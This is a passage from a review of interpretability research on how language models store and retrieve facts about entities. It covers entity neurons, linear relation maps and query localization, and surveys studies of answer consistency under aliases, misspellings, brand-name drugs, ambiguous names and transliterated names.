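Reversing the output of the neuron for Barack Obama nearly eliminated the model's ability to retrieve facts about him. His retrieval score fell from a normal value of 1 to 0.12, while Donald Trump's stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a comparably selective effect. Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating a neuron could make the model retrieve facts about an entity whose name was missing. They took 109 questions that the model could answer, replaced the name with "X", gave X an average representation of all the entities, and activated the missing entity's neuron. A correct answer was then among the model's five most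 probable next tokens for 63% of the questions, compared with 1.8% without the neuron or with a different entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength that worked best for each entity, so the 63% is somewhat inflated.

The top-ranked neuron stayed the same across most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", across several forms of "FBI" and across "Paris" in several languages. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons represent the entity itself and not a particular string of letters. That would help a model answer consistently across aliases, but these are three of the most famous entities in the training text, and their variants are common too. In the published list of neurons, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid also share a top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method takes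 its measurements at the last token, so at least some of these neurons may be detecting a word as much as an entity. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in most of the other models, apart from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, which had nearly the same neurons.

### Adding the entity's attributes

Once the model has a representation of the entity, it adds related information. Geva and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, using, for each model, about 1,200 facts it got right. They applied each model's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to vectors from earlier layers. At the last token of "Joe Montana", layer 22 of GPT-J gave words including "football", "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback".

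To measure this across all the subjects, they counted how many of the 50 most probable tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the last token of the name, and was much lower at other positions. For the average of the name's initial vectors, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J, so most of the related words must come from later processing. Removing the contributions of ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL cut the share in a later layer by about 88%, while removing attention's contributions cut it by less than 30%.

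Words can be related to a subject without being true of it. In GPT-2 XL's representation of Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The later steps therefore have to select from plausible wrong answers as well as the right one. This could explain why a small change of wording sometimes changes a model's answer from the correct city to another in the same part of the world.

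Later work has revised the claim that factual recall depends mainly on MLPs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models. Restoring early MLPs had the larger effect in GPT and LLaMA models, as in earlier work, but restoring early attention had the larger effect in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. However, holding that attention in its noisy state barely weakened the restored answer. Choe and colleagues argue that this second test did not block attention thoroughly enough. A third test, which removed attention's contributions entirely, again indicated that attention mattered more.

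These experiments used 100 facts per model, and the main results come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They are enough to show that the roles of attention and MLPs differ between models. They are also in slight tension with Yona and colleagues' evidence for individual MLP neurons, which was clearest in a larger Qwen model. The two findings could both be true if early attention assembles the name and MLP neurons then respond to it. The early layers at the end of the name are important in all of these results.

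### Bringing in the relation and extracting the answer

So far the model has a representation of the entity at the last token of its name, but it makes its prediction at the last token of the prompt. Only attention can move information between these positions. To find the layers where this happens, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the prompt's last token to selected earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. They call this method attention knockout.

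Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this drop came in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

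*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) confirmed this in four newer models with a more direct test, which copies the vector at the last token of one prompt into another prompt at the same layer. If a vector from a prompt about the language of France makes a prompt about the capital of France produce "French", the vector controls which relation the model applies. If a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan makes the same prompt produce "Tokyo", the vector controls the entity. This table shows the first layer at which each kind of copying worked more than 40% of the time both there and at the next layer tested.

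| Model | Total layers | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

Raising the threshold from 40% to 50% shrinks the gap from 10–16 layers to 4–10 layers, but the relation still comes first in every model.

Agarwal also copied vectors between prompts, for example from one about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France. At the best middle layer, the model then gave the equivalent of "French" in 79% to 86% of cases and the equivalent of "Japanese" in at most 11%. The copied vector evidently encodes an instruction such as "give the language" that the model can apply to whichever country is in the prompt. Meanwhile, the information about the country is still in the vectors at its name. Swapping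 those vectors in early layers changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while swapping the vectors at the last token almost never did. In late layers, the pattern reversed.

This is strong evidence that the models handle relation and entity separately, but the prompts were simple. They covered capitals, languages and chemical symbols, and five of the eight kinds of prompt were about words, such as past tenses and plurals. Agarwal did not test natural questions, and a country is a far easier subject than an obscure river or a person's birth name.

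The last step is to extract the answer. Geva and colleagues converted each layer's attention contribution at the last token into words and checked whether the top word was the model's final answer. It was in at least one layer for 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for the MLPs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention rate from 68% to 30%. Extraction involves selecting the answer from many candidates, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words decoded from the subject's representation.

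Some facts also seem to be stored in the attention heads. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights directly linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds. A fact can therefore be stored partly in the MLPs that process the name and partly in the heads that extract the answer, and a question may lead the model to use one well but the other poorly.

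### Relations as linear maps

The extraction step can be surprisingly simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single linear formula could replace everything that a model does between the subject's representation and the answer. If s is the representation of the subject and o is the vector from which the model predicts the object, the formula is

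o ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject of a relation. For "plays the instrument", they should turn the representation of Miles Davis into "trumpet" and that of Cat Stevens into "guitar". Hernandez and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affected o. This method tends to make W too weak, so the formula includes a constant, β, to correct for it. They then tried the formula on other subjects.

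The formula was tested on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only cases that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. That share covers all 47 relations, of which only 26 were factual. The others concerned language, common sense and social bias.

They also used the formula in reverse to calculate how the representation of Miles Davis would have to change for the model to answer "guitar". These changes usually worked for relations where the formula predicted the model's answers well, and the two success rates had a correlation of 0.84 across relations. This suggests that the model actually uses something close to the linear map.

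The method failed almost completely for some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear formula matched more than 6% of its answers. The worst relations generally had people or companies as their objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer. Answers are also easier to match by guessing when a relation has few possible ones, which is true of consistency scores too, but the formula nearly always beat guessing.

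A linear map can also show that a fact is present when the model gives a wrong answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. The model's top answer was correct for only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, but applying the relation's linear map to the last mention of the subject gave a correct top answer for 54%. The information was often present at the subject's name, but the wording of the prompt kept it from reaching the output.

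How well a linear map works for a relation depends strongly on how often the relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations from the same collection in two OLMo models and GPT-J, whose training text is public. For each relation, they counted how often each subject appeared together with its object and averaged the counts. They also measured how often editing the subject through the linear map changed the answer as intended. This success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the average count, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject alone and 0.59 for mentions of the object alone.

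In OLMo-7B, editing succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Versions of the OLMo models saved during training followed the same pattern, so a relation with very frequent pairs could have a good linear map early in training. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so a rare subject in a common relation could still benefit from a map the model learned from better-known subjects. The study did not change the training text, so other differences between relations may explain part of the apparent effect of frequency.

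A model can recall facts accurately even when a linear map approximates the relation poorly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although stars and their constellations had appeared together in its training data only about 21 times on average. Editing through the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time for this relation. The model must have another way of retrieving these facts, and nobody has shown whether it is more sensitive to wording. Both studies of linear maps measured accuracy and editing success, but not whether a model's answers stay the same across paraphrases.

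### When the wording changes which neurons matter

If a fact had a fixed place in the model, the same neurons should matter however the question is phrased. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with ParaRel's paraphrases. For each wording of a fact, they used existing methods to find the MLP neurons that contributed most to the correct answer, known as knowledge neurons. They then calculated an overlap score:

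neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording.

If three wordings have ten neurons each and two of the wordings share one neuron, the score is 1/29, or about 0.03. Chen and colleagues call facts that score below their cut-off inconsistent knowledge, and these facts also averaged about 0.03 in Llama-3-8B. Under all three methods of finding neurons, 77% of facts fell in this group, compared with 55% in Llama-2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. The cut-off is partly a matter of choice, but even the facts above it averaged less than 0.2 in Llama-3-8B.

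Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons for one wording. In Llama-3-8B, erasure worked about equally well on that wording for facts below the cut-off (0.34) and above it (0.28). On the other wordings, it scored 0.04 for facts below the cut-off and 0.30 for those above it. Removing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score on other wordings for facts below the cut-off from 0.04 to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled a standard measure of the model's error in predicting ordinary text. The model's score on unrelated questions was 0.50, compared with 0.90 when they removed the neurons for only one wording.

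Attention seems to determine which of these neurons become active. Weakening the strongest attention links for one wording made the knowledge neurons for that wording less active but hardly affected those for other wordings. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, which they call query localization.

The differences that Chen and colleagues found seriously challenge the idea that each fact is stored in one place, but they conflict less with the four steps. When templates begin with the subject, each neuron at the name has the same activity in every wording. The differences must therefore come from neurons that act on later words, or from neurons at the name whose output is used in one wording but not in another. In either case, much of the variation could arise in the relation and extraction steps. The overlap score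 also compares neurons rather than answers, so a fact can score close to zero even if the model answers every wording correctly.

Elazar and colleagues found something similar in BERT. They filled ParaRel's templates with subjects and collected the final-layer vectors at the mask, where BERT predicts the answer. The vectors mostly grouped by template, whereas they should have grouped by subject if they mainly represented facts. This was true even for the capital relation, which BERT answers very consistently. Across relations, the grouping had almost no correlation with consistency in all but one of the models.

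The result therefore can't explain why BERT is inconsistent. Elazar and colleagues suggest that most of the distance between two such vectors reflects features of the sentence that don't affect the answer, and that only a small part of each vector determines the answer. This explanation also reconciles their finding with that of Sakata and colleagues, who saw vectors group by entity. Sakata and colleagues measured vectors at the entity's name, where grouping was best in the early layers, and kept only the dimensions that best distinguished entities, whereas Elazar and colleagues measured whole vectors in the last layer at the position of the answer.

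### Predictions for aliases, unusual wordings and rare entities

The three accounts lead to different expectations about when a model will fail. The table below extends their reasoning to consistency, which they were not designed to predict.

| Account | Unfamiliar alias | Unusual relation wording | Rare entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | The early layers do not recognise the entity, so most facts about it fail under that name | The entity is recognised but the wrong relation reaches the end of the prompt, so many subjects fail in the same way | The representation contains few correct attributes, so facts fail under every name and wording |
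| Linear maps | Failure depends on whether the relation is sensitive to the difference between the two names | The answer holds if the wording leads to the same map | A map learned from other subjects may help, if the fact is in the representation |
| Query localization | Success with one name need not carry over to another | Success with one wording need not carry over to another, even for the same fact | Facts may depend more on the exact wording |

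The linear account makes the most precise prediction about aliases. Suppose "Stevie Wonder" gives the representation s and "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" gives s′. The outputs for a linear relation will then differ by

βW(s′ − s).

If W is insensitive to the difference between s and s′, the answer will stay the same. The same alias could therefore leave the answer about Wonder's occupation unchanged but change the one about his birthplace, especially if several cities were already almost equally probable. The four-step account also allows for this, since the model might recognize from an alias that the subject is a musician without recognizing which one.

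In their work on query localization, Chen and colleagues speculate that the neurons for a fact stay the same across wordings when the model has learned the fact well. If so, facts about rare entities should be more fragile, and a model might answer one wording correctly and fail on all the others. The four-step account instead suggests that the model will more often fail on every wording, because if the MLPs never add an attribute to the representation, the model cannot use it however the question is worded, unless an attention head supplies it.

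One way to compare the accounts is to ask for the same facts using every combination of several names and several wordings. If the model mostly processes names and relations separately, an alias that fails in one wording should tend to fail in all of them, and a poor wording should tend to fail for all the names. If each query has its own neurons, failures should be scattered, with a name working in one wording but not another. Some scatter would appear in either case, because an alias that barely works in a clear wording may fail in a poor one, even if the poor wording works for better-known names.

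## Aliases, abbreviations and misspellings

A language model can be right about an entity under one name and wrong under another, and how often this happens depends on the kind of name. In an early test of Pythia-12B, 84% of correct answers stayed correct when the spelling changed, such as when an accent was missing, but only 69% did when the name was replaced with an alternative name or an abbreviation. Models still seem to connect an entity's names to some extent, since they tend to do better under a rare name if the training text often mentions the entity under its other names.

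Most of this evidence comes from RedirectQA, a test that Nishida and colleagues built from Wikipedia's redirects. Its questions vary the subject's name while keeping the relation and the correct answer the same. Here, "alias" means any redirect name, including misspellings.

### How RedirectQA works

The test developed from a pilot with PopQA, a set of questions that Mallen and colleagues made from Wikidata in 2023. Nishida and colleagues paired each canonical name with its redirects and asked Pythia-12B the same question with both names. In 23.7% of the 14,489 pairs, the model answered correctly with only one of the two names.

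| | Right under canonical name | Wrong under canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under alias | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under alias | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Accuracy was 49% with canonical names and 34% with aliases. When an alias replaced the canonical name, 40% of the model's correct answers became wrong, and only 8% of its wrong answers became correct.

For the main test, Nishida and colleagues started again from Wikidata, with 16 relations such as occupation, sport and place of birth. They removed subjects that share a canonical name with another entity, and facts whose subject or object had no Wikipedia page views in 2024. From a random 500,000 of the remaining facts, they kept those whose subject had at least one suitable redirect. They also discarded any redirect that was another Wikidata entity's main English name, and removed some redirects of the most common types, such as names without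 accents.

This left 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of a canonical name and an alias. Of the aliases, 8,667 are alternative names or abbreviations, 4,928 are spelling variants and 2,884 are common errors, with some in more than one group. Each fact has barely more than one alias on average, so comparing two kinds of alias mostly means comparing different entities.

Each question has two wordings, one from PopQA and one that GPT-4o wrote. The worked examples before each question come from the other fifteen relations, so they don't show the model a typical answer for the relation being tested. Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models: ten from the Pythia, OLMo 2 and OpenSciRef families, which have public training text, plus Llama 3.1 8B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and GPT-4o-mini. All the questions are in English. Names in other scripts raise further problems, and *Measuring the Effect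 of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) mentions no earlier analysis of subject aliases in multilingual tests.

### Results by type of name

Across the 13 models, answers were most stable with spelling variants and least stable with alternative names and abbreviations, with common errors generally in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Answers were more stable with long forms of a name, possibly because these often contain the words of the canonical name. For example, Pythia-12B identified Kevin Kiermaier as a baseball player under both that name and "Kevin James Kiermaier", but it changed the genre of the video game Neverwinter Nights 2: Mysteries of Westgate from "RPG" to "action" when the question called it "NWN2:MOW".

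Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones in several families, but not for every model or type of name. GPT-4o-mini also switched between right and wrong answers. The second wording produced much the same pattern, so the differences between types of name don't depend on one template.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*, reported results for Pythia-12B on an earlier version of the test, which had 12,468 pairs. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their counts.

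| Type of alias | Pairs | Right under canonical name | Right answers kept under alias | Correctness agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 7,104 | 43% | 84.2% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Common errors | 705 | 26% | 71.3% | 90% | 0.71 |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 4,731 | 24% | 68.6% | 88% | 0.65 |

Correctness agreement varies little with the type of alias, because pairs with two wrong answers raise the score in the groups with lower accuracy. Kappa and the share of right answers that the model kept both differ clearly between spelling variants and alternative names. The difference between common errors and alternative names is less certain, because the model was right under the canonical name in only 181 of the common-error pairs.

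The spelling group also has much higher accuracy under the canonical name. Its facts may be easier or its entities better known, and the model may recall well-learned facts more consistently under any name. Some of the gap between 84% and 69% could therefore come from differences between the entities. A test that gave each entity both a spelling variant and an alternative name would show how much.

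These figures also don't show how often the two answers in a pair matched. In 62% of the pairs in the earlier version, both answers were wrong, and the scoring doesn't check whether they were the same. The share of all pairs with matching answers could therefore be anywhere from about 28%, if none of those wrong answers matched, to about 89%, if all of them did.

A one-letter misspelling can be a large change for a model, because the tokenizer may split the name differently. Pythia-12B answered "baseball player" for the occupation of Stan Coveleski but "actor" for "Stan Covaleski". It gave baseball as Carl Pavano's sport but ice hockey for "Karl Pavano". Most people would guess that these were misspellings, especially if they knew the correct name.

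Initialisms have a further disadvantage, because the same few letters often stand for several things. Nishida and colleagues removed aliases that were another entity's main name, but this filter doesn't exclude initials that are also an alias of another entity. Some failures may therefore be answers about the wrong entity.

### When the alias works better

Sometimes the model answers incorrectly when given the canonical name but correctly when given an alias. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked about José García Castro's sport, but correctly answered "soccer" when given his nickname, Pepillo II. It called the musician George Clanton a boxer but identified him as a singer when given Mirror Kisses, another name he has performed under.

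Nishida and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the best name for human readers is not always the best name for a model. This is plausible for someone like José García Castro, whose full name consists of common Spanish names. A distinctive nickname may identify him more clearly.

Lucky guesses could also produce some of these successes. Soccer is a likely sport for someone with a Spanish nickname, and Mirror Kisses sounds more like a musical act than a boxer. The model also seems to give common answers for unfamiliar names, since it answered "actor" for both Jack Back and Stan Covaleski. When such an answer happens to be correct, the model appears to recall a fact under the alias that it couldn't recall under the canonical name. In the earlier version of RedirectQA, the model was right under the alias in 5.8% of pairs where it had failed under the canonical name. Without an estimate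 of how often guessing would succeed for each relation, this figure can't be read as the share of facts accessible only through an alias.

### Entity frequency and surface frequency

If a model stored facts separately for each name, its accuracy on questions about Jack Back would depend on how often the training text mentions "Jack Back", and not on how often it mentions "David Guetta". If the two names gave access to the same facts, mentions of "David Guetta" should also improve its accuracy on questions about Jack Back.

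To test this, Nishida and colleagues searched the training text of the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 models with software that links names to Wikipedia entries. They searched all of the Pile (about 300 billion tokens) and a tenth of the OLMo 2 text. They took the logarithms of entity frequency and surface frequency, and dropped every case where either frequency was zero. For the Pile, this left only 4,284 of the 30,560 pairs of a fact and a name, so the analysis leaves out the rarest aliases.

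For canonical names in Pythia-12B, accuracy correlated with entity frequency at 0.244 and with surface frequency at 0.197. For aliases, the correlations were 0.196 and 0.146. These correlations can't separate the effects of the two frequencies, because each mention of a name raises both counts.

A partial correlation removes this overlap. To find what entity frequency adds to surface frequency, the calculation has three steps:

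1. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from surface frequency, and keep the prediction errors.
2. Fit another line that predicts entity frequency from surface frequency, and keep those errors too.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors.

A positive result means that, among names with the same number of mentions, the model tends to do better on those whose entities have more mentions in total. If E is entity frequency, S is surface frequency and A is accuracy, the three steps give the same result as

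r(E, A | S) = (r(E, A) − r(S, A) × r(E, S)) / √((1 − r(S, A)²)(1 − r(E, S)²)).

The published figures imply that the correlation between entity frequency and surface frequency, r(E, S), was about 0.83 for canonical names. This overlap would account for a correlation of 0.197 × 0.83, or about 0.16, between entity frequency and accuracy. The actual correlation was 0.244, and dividing the remaining 0.08 by the square root in the partial correlation formula gives the reported partial correlation of 0.148. The overlap also accounts for a correlation of 0.244 × 0.83, or about 0.20, between surface frequency and accuracy. This is all of the actual correlation of 0.197, so the partial correlation is close to zero, at −0.009.

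With aliases, the two frequencies correlated at only about 0.46, and both remained somewhat associated with accuracy. The pattern varied between models, as these partial correlations show.

| Model | Canonical names: entity frequency | Canonical names: surface frequency | Aliases: entity frequency | Aliases: surface frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.161 | −0.050 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
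| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

The result for canonical names is the stronger evidence that facts learned under one name carry over to an entity's other names. If the total number of mentions is fixed, a higher count for the canonical name means fewer mentions under other names. The partial correlation for surface frequency was near zero in all ten models (−0.084 to 0.010), which suggests that mentions under other names helped the models about as much as mentions under the canonical name.

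However, many of these other mentions are probably short forms that appear near the full name. For example, a news article may introduce someone by their full name and then use only the surname. A model could learn from such articles that both names refer to the same person, but it might not learn this for a birth name or pseudonym that rarely appears beside the canonical name.

For aliases, the relative importance of entity frequency and alias frequency depends on the model. In the Pythia family, entity frequency mattered more as the models grew. In OLMo 2 it mattered less, and in the 32-billion-parameter model alias frequency had the stronger association with accuracy. One possible reason is that the larger OLMo models have already learned most of the facts about well-known entities, so their remaining errors depend more on whether they can link the alias to the entity. The OLMo models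 also differed in their amount of training, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

Very rare aliases don't explain the association with entity frequency. When Nishida and colleagues kept only aliases with more than ten mentions, the association remained significant in every model. Surface frequency no longer had a significant independent association in Pythia or OpenSciRef, but it did in OLMo 2.

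All these associations are weak. A partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy that surface frequency leaves unexplained. Counting errors could produce part of this correlation. If the software misses some mentions of an alias, the entity's total count may partly compensate for them and seem to predict accuracy independently. Facts about well-known entities may also be easier to guess. The results are evidence against a model storing facts completely separately for each name, but they don't show that it has a single record accessible through every name.

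### Recognising that two names belong together

A model might answer incorrectly when a question uses an alias because it hasn't learned that the alias and the canonical name refer to the same entity. Nishida and colleagues tested this by asking Pythia-12B yes-or-no questions such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. For each true pair they made two false ones, one by replacing a random character in a name and the other by substituting a similar entity.

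The model accepted 33% of the true pairs and 29% of the false ones. Its average accuracy across true and false pairs was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. It accepted about half of the true initialisms but only 31% of the spelling variants and 21% of the common errors. In the factual questions, however, spelling variants had been the most stable and initialisms among the least stable. Success on these yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't predict which aliases will work in a factual question.

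The results may depend more on the questions than on the names. Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions, and the questions require it to understand terms such as "initialism". Some of the false pairs for the misspelling question are also doubtful, because a name with a random wrong letter is arguably a misspelling.

A model's ability to confirm that two names refer to the same thing can also be separate from how it handles those names in a question. In the four-step account of retrieval, an alias works if the early layers turn it into a representation like the one for the canonical name. A model could do this without being able to confirm that the names match, or could confirm the match without forming similar representations. Studies of drug names provide clearer evidence of the second case.

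### Brand and generic drug names

Most drugs have a generic name, such as ibuprofen, and one or more brand names, such as Advil. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, 2024) replaced generic names with brand names in questions from two medical exam sets, MedQA and MedMCQA. They began with 2,271 generic drugs from a US government database and narrowed these to 525 pairs of one generic name and one brand name. Two physicians then removed questions that no longer made sense, for example because the brand was a skin cream and the patient needed an injection. This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

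Accuracy fell by about four points on average. These are some of the results, averaged over the two sets.

| Model | Original questions | With brand names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

The drop for GPT-4o is a net loss of 21 correct answers out of 726 questions. More answers may have changed, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. The figures for some commercial models also look odd. GPT-3.5 scored 97% on the original questions, well above GPT-4o, and the increase for Gemini 1 Pro has no obvious explanation. The drop was more regular among the open models, as all those with at least 7 billion parameters lost accuracy.

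The larger models correctly matched brand names with generic drug names in more than 97% of multiple-choice questions. Recognising a pair among a few options is easier than using it unprompted in a question about a patient, but failure to learn the pairs can't explain most of the drop.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They searched Dolma for eight-word sequences from each test and found matches for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. Since the questions overwhelmingly use generic names, a model that has memorised the original text might answer wrongly when the name changes. Results from medical versions of Llama-3-8B fit this explanation. Further training raised their scores on the original questions from 60% to 80% or more, but doubled the drop in score when brand names replaced generic ones.

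The comparison between the two exams is less convincing. Accuracy fell more on MedMCQA than on MedQA, even though far fewer MedMCQA questions were in Dolma. Gallifant and colleagues argue that memorisation limited the drop on MedQA, and point out that an OLMo model trained only on Dolma lost three points on MedMCQA but none on MedQA. But this model scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it had little accuracy to lose. MedQA questions also tend to be long case descriptions with many clues besides the drug's name.

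How often a name appears in text is another likely cause. Across the drugs that Gallifant and colleagues counted in Dolma, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. The gap may be smaller for the names in the test, because many of the counted brands did not appear in the final questions.

Generic drug names also contain information that brand names often lack. The ending "-cillin" marks a group of antibiotics that includes ampicillin. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name? Morphological Shortcuts by LLMs in Pharmacology*, attached real endings to invented stems and found that models often treated the resulting names as real drugs of the corresponding class, describing "dimicillin", for example, as an antibiotic. In multiple-choice questions, this effect was stronger in larger models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, than in 7-billion-parameter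 ones.

Mo and colleagues then measured how much a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name. They compared the probability of the correct definition under the real name, under a name that keeps only the real ending, and under a completely invented name:

affix score = (P(real ending only) − P(invented)) / (P(real name) − P(invented)).

If these probabilities are 0.7 for "dimicillin", 0.9 for "ampicillin" and 0.1 for the invented "dimiglimto", the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which means that three-quarters of the model's gain from the real name comes from its ending. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the ending for 120 of 653 drugs and on the complete name for 115. For most of the others, the real name gave it no reliable advantage over an invented one.

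The affix score tended to be higher for drugs that were rarer in the training text, with a correlation of −0.21. A model can therefore answer correctly about an obscure drug because its generic name contains the answer. If a question uses a brand name with no such ending, the model may fail because it never had a separate fact about the drug to retrieve. Mo and colleagues did not test brand names, so it is unknown how much this contributed to the drop in the exam questions. The same problem complicates the results from RedirectQA, where a right answer under the canonical name may come partly from clues in the name, such as clues to a person's nationality.

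### One name for several entities

A model can also answer incorrectly because a name fits more than one entity. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 company names that also refer to something else, such as an animal, a fruit or a person. They first confirmed that every model could describe either meaning when the prompt specified it, as in "fruit Apple" or "company Apple".

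They then asked for a property that was meant to identify the right meaning. For example, a question about Apple's founding year should be read as being about the company, and one about its colour as being about the fruit. They checked only whether the reply was about the right meaning, not whether the fact was correct. The models chose the right meaning 80% of the time when the question gave only the name and 90.5% when it also gave the type, an average of 85.3% overall.

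Sedova and colleagues asked each model to sort the names into groups without further context, to find out which meaning it preferred. When questions gave only the name, the models chose correctly 85.4% of the time for their preferred meaning and 74.5% for the other. Stating the entity type in the question raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%.

The preferred meaning was often the more popular one. The table compares Wikipedia page views over nine years with the number of models that understood a question about the non-company meaning.

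| Name and intended meaning | Views for company | Views for intended meaning | Right with name only | Right with type added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, mythical warrior | 38.7 million | 5.1 million | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Boeing, person | 10.8 million | 0.7 million | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Disney, person | 20.9 million | 31.7 million | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Jaguar, animal | 8.0 million | 11.9 million | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

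When asked for Boeing's date of birth, Llama-3 gave the company's founding date and mentioned William E. Boeing as a founder in the same sentence. The model answered about the company even though it had information about a person with that name.

Popularity can't explain the result for Jaguar, since the animal has more page views than the car maker. The wording of the question probably caused it, because asking for the speed of a Jaguar also makes sense if Jaguar is a car. Some replies about the colour of Apple described the company's products or branding. Some of the errors are therefore reasonable readings of a vague question. The hint about type could also be awkward, as in "a person Disney", and fewer models answered about Walt Disney with this hint than without it.

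The models were not always consistent even after choosing the right meaning. Sedova and colleagues took facts from each model's replies and asked the same model to confirm them. Llama-3 confirmed more than 80%, while Mistral-7B left more than 30% unconfirmed for preferred meanings and more than 60% for the others. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that date as his birthday. Confusing two entities can't explain this error, since the reply has the right person and date.

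Adding a short description to a name is a simple way to reduce ambiguity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) does this in a test of 36 frontier models, which are asked about a named person or thing with a given role. A model passes only if it gives a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the description. This requirement also guards against the kind of guessing that makes results with aliases hard to interpret. However, the test measures whether models recognise an entity, and doesn't compare results across the entity's different names. The strongest models tested in RedirectQA are much weaker than those now available, so its results don't show how often current frontier models still fail when a question uses an alias.

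## Transliterated and translated names

Language models are often less reliable with names in scripts such as Devanagari and Arabic than with the same names in the Latin alphabet. Most multilingual tests translate the whole question, and only a few studies change the name alone, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the name itself.

A name in another script is a harder case than an ordinary alias. Many aliases, such as "Kevin James Kiermaier", repeat part of the canonical name, but "Стиви Уандер", the Russian form of "Stevie Wonder", may share no tokens with the English form. A question with the Russian name is usually in Russian too, so its wording, grammar and expected answer also change.

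Transliteration spells a name in another script, roughly by its sound. Translation uses whatever name the other language has, which can be unrelated, as with "Germany" and "Deutschland". *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) points out that transliteration can show that two spellings are plausibly the same name, but not that they refer to the same person.

Researchers use three kinds of test, and only the name swap isolates the name.

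| Test | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Name swap | "Paris is the capital of" becomes "باريس is the capital of" | Nothing, but the sentence now mixes two languages |
| Translated question | The whole question is in Arabic | The wording, the grammar and the language of the answer |
| Grammatical correction | A Russian verb takes its feminine form to agree with a woman's name | Often the wording, and sometimes the name |

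### Swapping only the name

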